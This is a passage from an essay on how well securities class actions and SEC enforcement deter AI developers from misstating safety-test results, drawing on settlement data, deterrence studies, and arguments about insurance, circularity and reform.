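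For companies as large as the leading developers, the share of estimated losses that investors usually recover is the better guide. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements 2025 Review & Analysis* puts the median for fraud cases that settled in 2025 at 6.5 per cent, and at 3 per cent where estimated losses were above $1 billion. In the Ninth Circuit, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, the median for cases of all sizes was 4.7 per cent, the lowest ever recorded there. The typical case took three and a half years to settle, long enough for a developer to have replaced the model in question several times.

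### Class actions and the SEC compared

The original reports confirm Labaton's comparison of how much class actions and the SEC each recovered for investors in 2024, and the gap was similar in 2025.

| Year | Class action settlements (2025 dollars) | Returned to investors by the SEC (year to September) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.8 billion | $345 million |
| 2025 | $3.0 billion | $262 million |
| 2026 | Year not over | $731 million |

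The class action figures come from Cornerstone Research. The SEC figures come from the agency's results for 2024, its latest results (2026), and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which reproduces the agency's announcement.

Class action settlements produced about eleven times as much money as the SEC returned in both 2024 and 2025, but single years exaggerate the gap because the SEC's payments are uneven. From 2021 to 2024, settlements totalled about $14.3 billion and the SEC returned a little over $2.7 billion, a ratio of about five to one. The settlement figures include lawyers' fees, and if those took a quarter, the ratio falls to about four to one.

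The SEC obtains orders for far more money than it collects, and it returns less than it collects to investors because much of the money goes to the Treasury. The SEC (2026) reported orders for $17.9 billion in the year to September 2025, but most of that came from old litigation over an $8 billion Ponzi scheme. Without that litigation and some other amounts, the total was about $2.7 billion. The agency can therefore look better or worse than private lawyers depending on which figure is used.

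The threat to a single company may be modest, because a few very large settlements make up most of the money paid in class actions. Between 2016 and 2024, 7 per cent of settlements accounted for 65 per cent of the total. A company that expects to pay $17 million, roughly the median settlement in 2025, may treat it as a business expense.

One advantage of the SEC's cases is that they often target individuals as well as companies. Two-thirds of the standalone cases it filed in the year to September 2026 included charges against at least one individual. However, the number of standalone cases fell from 303 to 235 in a year. The agency says it has stopped pursuing high case numbers so that it can concentrate on fraud and other serious harm to investors. A developer that invented a test result should still be a target under that policy, but fewer cases overall leave a larger gap for private suits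 to fill.

### Whether the threat of a suit makes companies more honest

It is hard to learn about deterrence by comparing companies that investors have sued with companies they haven't, because something had usually gone wrong at the sued companies before the suit. Researchers need a change in the law that affected some companies but not other, similar ones.

A 1999 Ninth Circuit ruling in a case against the computer maker Silicon Graphics created a natural experiment. The court read the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act as requiring investors to allege facts that pointed to deliberate recklessness, a stricter standard than other appeals courts used. The ruling suddenly made it harder to sue a company in California than one in New York.

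*Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (Hopkins, 2018) compares companies inside and outside the Ninth Circuit before and after the 1999 ruling. As an invented example, suppose that 4 in every 100 companies misreported their accounts in both regions before the ruling, and that afterwards 7 did in the Ninth Circuit and 5 did elsewhere. Misreporting rose by 3 in the Ninth Circuit and by 1 elsewhere, so the method attributes the difference of 2 to the ruling. Hopkins found that misreporting increased in the Ninth Circuit relative to the rest of the country, as one would expect if class actions had been deterring it.

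This is probably the best evidence that the suits make companies more truthful. The main worry is timing, because the Ninth Circuit includes Silicon Valley and the ruling came a few months before the technology bubble burst. Technology companies were then under unusual pressure to improve their figures, so a comparison group with fewer of them might have behaved differently even without the ruling. But researchers can only count misreporting that someone discovers, and if fewer lawsuits also meant fewer discoveries, the true effect was larger than the measured one.

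*Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei, 2019) used the same ruling and two other legal changes to study how often managers published earnings forecasts. The affected companies published fewer forecasts when the law made suits less likely, and more when it made suits more likely. A company that warns investors early about a bad quarter leaves less time for people to buy at an inflated price, so it has less to pay if they sue. A developer that announces good test results and then gets a bad one has a similar reason to publish the bad result quickly. A developer that has said nothing about its tests lacks this reason, because it has no inflated price to correct.

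Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) seem to point the other way. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, they followed companies involved in 827 disclosure-related class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. They found no sign that the companies gave investors more or better information afterwards. The companies generally cut back on the kinds of information that investors could later hold against them.

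The two findings can both be true. Houston and colleagues studied the threat of a suit, which every listed company faces, while Rogers and Van Buskirk studied companies that had just been through one. A company that investors have sued is often in trouble, and may stop forecasting because it can no longer predict the year ahead. But that doesn't explain the whole result, which supports the worry that a developer sued over a detailed system card would make the next one shorter. Its rivals might publish bad results sooner, or might shorten their own cards too.

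Class actions can deter only lies that might come out, and investors' lawyers seldom uncover them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases revealed by someone other than the company's management, employees revealed 17 per cent, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent, the SEC 7 per cent and law firms about 3 per cent.

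"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" reports that employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care employees can often claim a share of what the government recovers when a company has defrauded it. This suggests that paying insiders encourages them to report fraud. The SEC's reward programme, which Congress created after the period the paper covers, might also encourage people who run safety tests to come forward.

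Dyck, Morse and Zingales drew their cases from class actions, so they missed any fraud that nobody sued over. Their paper *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) estimates that only about one in three frauds normally comes to light. They based this on the number of frauds that emerged at former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Those companies had to hire new auditors, who examined their books with unusual suspicion. The share could well be lower for fraud involving safety tests, because no outside auditor routinely checks the tests.

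This research concerns accounts, forecasts and fraud, and none of it measures whether a product became safer. A company can become more truthful without becoming safer, for example by admitting that it skipped a test. Hopkins's study would be difficult to repeat for system cards, even in ten years. Companies that misstate their accounts usually have to publish corrected ones, which researchers can count, but developers have no general duty to correct a wrong system card.

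Boeing's history gives little reason to think such suits improve safety itself. The company had been defending a class action over the two 737 MAX crashes for more than four years when a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in January 2024. Nobody can tell from one company, with nothing to compare it with, whether things would have been worse without the suit, but the suit clearly didn't solve Boeing's safety problem.

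### What a false claim might cost

A rough calculation gives a sense of how much a developer has to fear. Suppose it lies about a safety test, and its shareholders' losses would come to $10 billion if the truth came out. At 3 per cent, the settlement would be $300 million. If the lie has a one in three chance of coming to light, and investors get a settlement in 8 out of 22 cases, the expected cost is:

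$300 million × 1/3 × 8/22 ≈ $36 million

Suppose the developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, and skipping the test lets it launch a model one week earlier. If the launch raises that week's revenue by 5 per cent, the company takes in an extra $48 million. This is revenue, not profit, and the probabilities used in this estimate come from a few AI cases and from older frauds of other kinds, so the result could easily be several times too high or too low. Still, the settlement alone does not look like a strong reason to run the test.

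The company would also have to pay its own lawyers, and it might lose customers. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that the government had pursued for misrepresenting their finances. They estimated that damage to a company's reputation cost it more than seven times as much as all the legal penalties combined, including class action settlements. If that held for AI developers, most of the deterrence would come from the market, and a class action would help mainly by publicising the lie.

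Loss of trust may do less to deter companies from creating the most serious dangers. A company that cheats its investors or customers loses their trust, but people with no dealings with the company can't punish it by leaving. When Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) examined companies that had broken environmental laws, they found that the companies' market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties. A model that helps a stranger build a weapon is in some ways more like pollution than like false accounts. Customers might keep using it, especially if it is the best model available.

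### Shareholders paying shareholders

The most common objection to securities class actions, which lawyers call the circularity problem, is that the wrong people pay. Shareholders own the company that funds the settlement, so one group of innocent investors compensates another.

In the earlier example of the missing safety tests, the company settled for $45 million with investors who had bought 300 million shares. Suppose the company has a billion shares and the lawyers take a quarter of the settlement. An index fund owns a million shares, 300,000 of which it bought while the false claim was inflating the price. The fund receives $33,750, but as a part owner of the company it also bears $45,000 of the settlement. Its net loss is $11,250, which equals its share of the lawyers' fees.

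Another investor who bought all of her million shares during that time comes out $67,500 ahead, while one who bought them all before the false claim loses $45,000. But a fund that owns thousands of companies will gain and lose about equally often, so over the years it mostly pays lawyers to move its own money around. Bratton and Wachter add that the investors who most deserve compensation, those who read and rely on what companies publish, get too little because everyone in the class receives the same fraction of their loss.

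This argument is largely right about compensation, but it doesn't settle whether suits deter fraud, because a company may tell the truth to avoid a payment even if the payment would be circular. Bratton and Wachter reply that managers usually lie for their own benefit, to protect their jobs or bonuses, and then the company pays. They accept that company liability could deter fraud that serves the company's business.

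That exception matters a great deal here because a false claim about safety tests usually would serve the business. It helps sell the model to hospitals and banks, lets the company launch early, and keeps officials from asking questions. Suppose a developer skips a test for dangerous behaviour, claims to have run it, and sees its shares climb from $100 to $180 over the next year, partly because the early launch won customers. The shareholders who would fund a settlement didn't tell the lie, but it made them considerably richer. Taking away some of that gain is less unfair than the usual account of circularity suggests, and it gives the board a reason to care whether the tests took place.

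### Insurers, executives and the size of the fall

Insurance weakens the incentive these suits give companies to change their behaviour. Listed companies buy policies that cover their directors and officers, and usually the company too, against shareholder suits. These policies typically exclude deliberate fraud only after a court has made a final finding of it, so the exclusion doesn't apply when a case settles first. An insurer could still improve behaviour by demanding proof of safety testing before selling a policy, or by charging careless developers more. But Baker and Griffith (2010), who interviewed people throughout the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*, found that insurers did very little to monitor the companies they covered.

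Insurance does less to weaken deterrence for the largest developers, because their settlements can exceed their cover. If a company with $300 million of cover settled for $1 billion, it would have to pay the other $700 million itself. But a company whose shares are rising can afford that easily, and its shareholders may barely notice.

Executives almost never pay these settlements themselves. According to the D&O Diary, the federal judge Jed Rakoff wrote in a 2015 review of John Coffee's book *Entrepreneurial Litigation* that individual defendants typically settle for no more than their company-paid insurance covers. He found it hard to believe that this does much to deter the people who committed the fraud. In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of listed companies had paid any of their own money.

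In March 2026 a jury found Elon Musk liable for false or misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter, according to Cornerstone Research. The case was one of three securities class actions that reached a verdict in the first half of the year, and the defendants won the other two. Musk was the buyer of Twitter, so the investors had no company to collect from in his place.

A developer's founders do bear part of a settlement through their shares. A founder who owns 2 per cent of the company bears $20 million of a $1 billion settlement. But if the company has a billion shares and each has risen by $80, that founder has gained $1.6 billion. The settlement would hardly deter a rational founder. A ban on running a listed company would be a much more serious threat, and the SEC can seek one but class action lawyers can't.

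The D&O Diary disagrees with Rakoff about executives. It reports that, in its writer's experience of working with them, most go to great lengths to avoid a class action, by writing careful disclosures and controlling when insiders sell shares. It admits that this evidence is anecdotal, as Rakoff had said of all the evidence for deterrence. The executives it describes are also well-meaning, and so the least likely to invent a test result. The threat of a suit might lead them to have a number in the system card checked before publication, or removed.

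Lawyers who bring these suits are paid out of what they recover, so they look for cases with large losses. In the typical suit filed in the first half of 2026, the share price had fallen by 23 per cent at the end of the period the suit covered. AI suits made up 13 per cent of new filings and 73 per cent of the losses in market value, with most of that 73 per cent coming from a couple of cases.

In the earlier example, the developer's shares reached $180. A former tester reveals that the developer skipped the test, and the shares drop to $170. Within a week, the release of a new model excites investors, and the price averages $185 over the following 90 days. Because of the PSLRA's cap on damages, nobody who bought at or below $180 and kept her shares for those 90 days can recover anything. Only people who bought near the top and sold quickly have anything to claim. The class action is therefore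 worth almost nothing, even though the developer told a serious lie and the market reacted when it was exposed.

A company's size can make up for some of this. Between 2021 and 2025, lawyers filed 27 fraud suits in which a single piece of news had moved the share price by less than 3 per cent. Cornerstone Research found that the companies in these suits had a median value of $6 billion, three times the median for fraud suits generally. At a developer worth $2 trillion, a 3 per cent fall would be a loss of $60 billion, which would interest many lawyers if the price didn't recover first.

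### The public purpose of private suits

Defenders of class actions answer that the suits serve a public purpose as well as compensating shareholders. *Securities Class Action as Public Law*, a reply to Bratton and Wachter, praises their work but accuses them of assuming that these suits have "only a private and not a public mission". If the mission is public, it matters less that the money circulates among shareholders, just as people accept speeding fines even though a fine leaves the driver's family poorer.

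This is a good answer to the complaint about compensation, but it doesn't by itself show that the public mission succeeds. That would take evidence like Hopkins's, or cases in which private suits revealed facts that officials had missed or played down. Rakoff, who is otherwise sceptical, gives some support on the second point. He thinks securities class actions have exposed abuses that the SEC's more modest approach seemed to trivialise. In the Enron scandal, for example, the SEC recovered $450 million and the class action $7.2 billion.

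But Enron had collapsed. Investors are unlikely to sue the developer while its shares are rising, and without a suit there will be no complaint for journalists to read and no order to hand over the test logs. The suits can therefore serve their public purpose only if investors lose money first.

Both main reform proposals would help with this. Coffee wants government agencies to hire private lawyers, supervise them, and pay them a share of what they recover. An agency could then bring more cases than its own staff can handle, and could insist on pursuing executives. Rakoff calls the idea sound but doubts that many agencies will adopt it, although the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation already does something similar. For AI, much would depend on the size of the penalties. A lawyer who receives a quarter of the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53 would earn $250,000, which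 might not cover experts' fees.

Bratton and Wachter would go further and make investors prove that they had personally relied on a false statement, which would end most class actions under Rule 10b-5. They would also give the SEC more resources to pursue the individuals responsible. An index fund that had never read a system card would lose its claim. The public would instead rely on the SEC, which can demand the test logs and can bring a case while the share price is still rising, because it doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. This system would work better against the developer in this example if the SEC used its powers, but worse in any year when the agency had other priorities, since few private investors could sue in its place.
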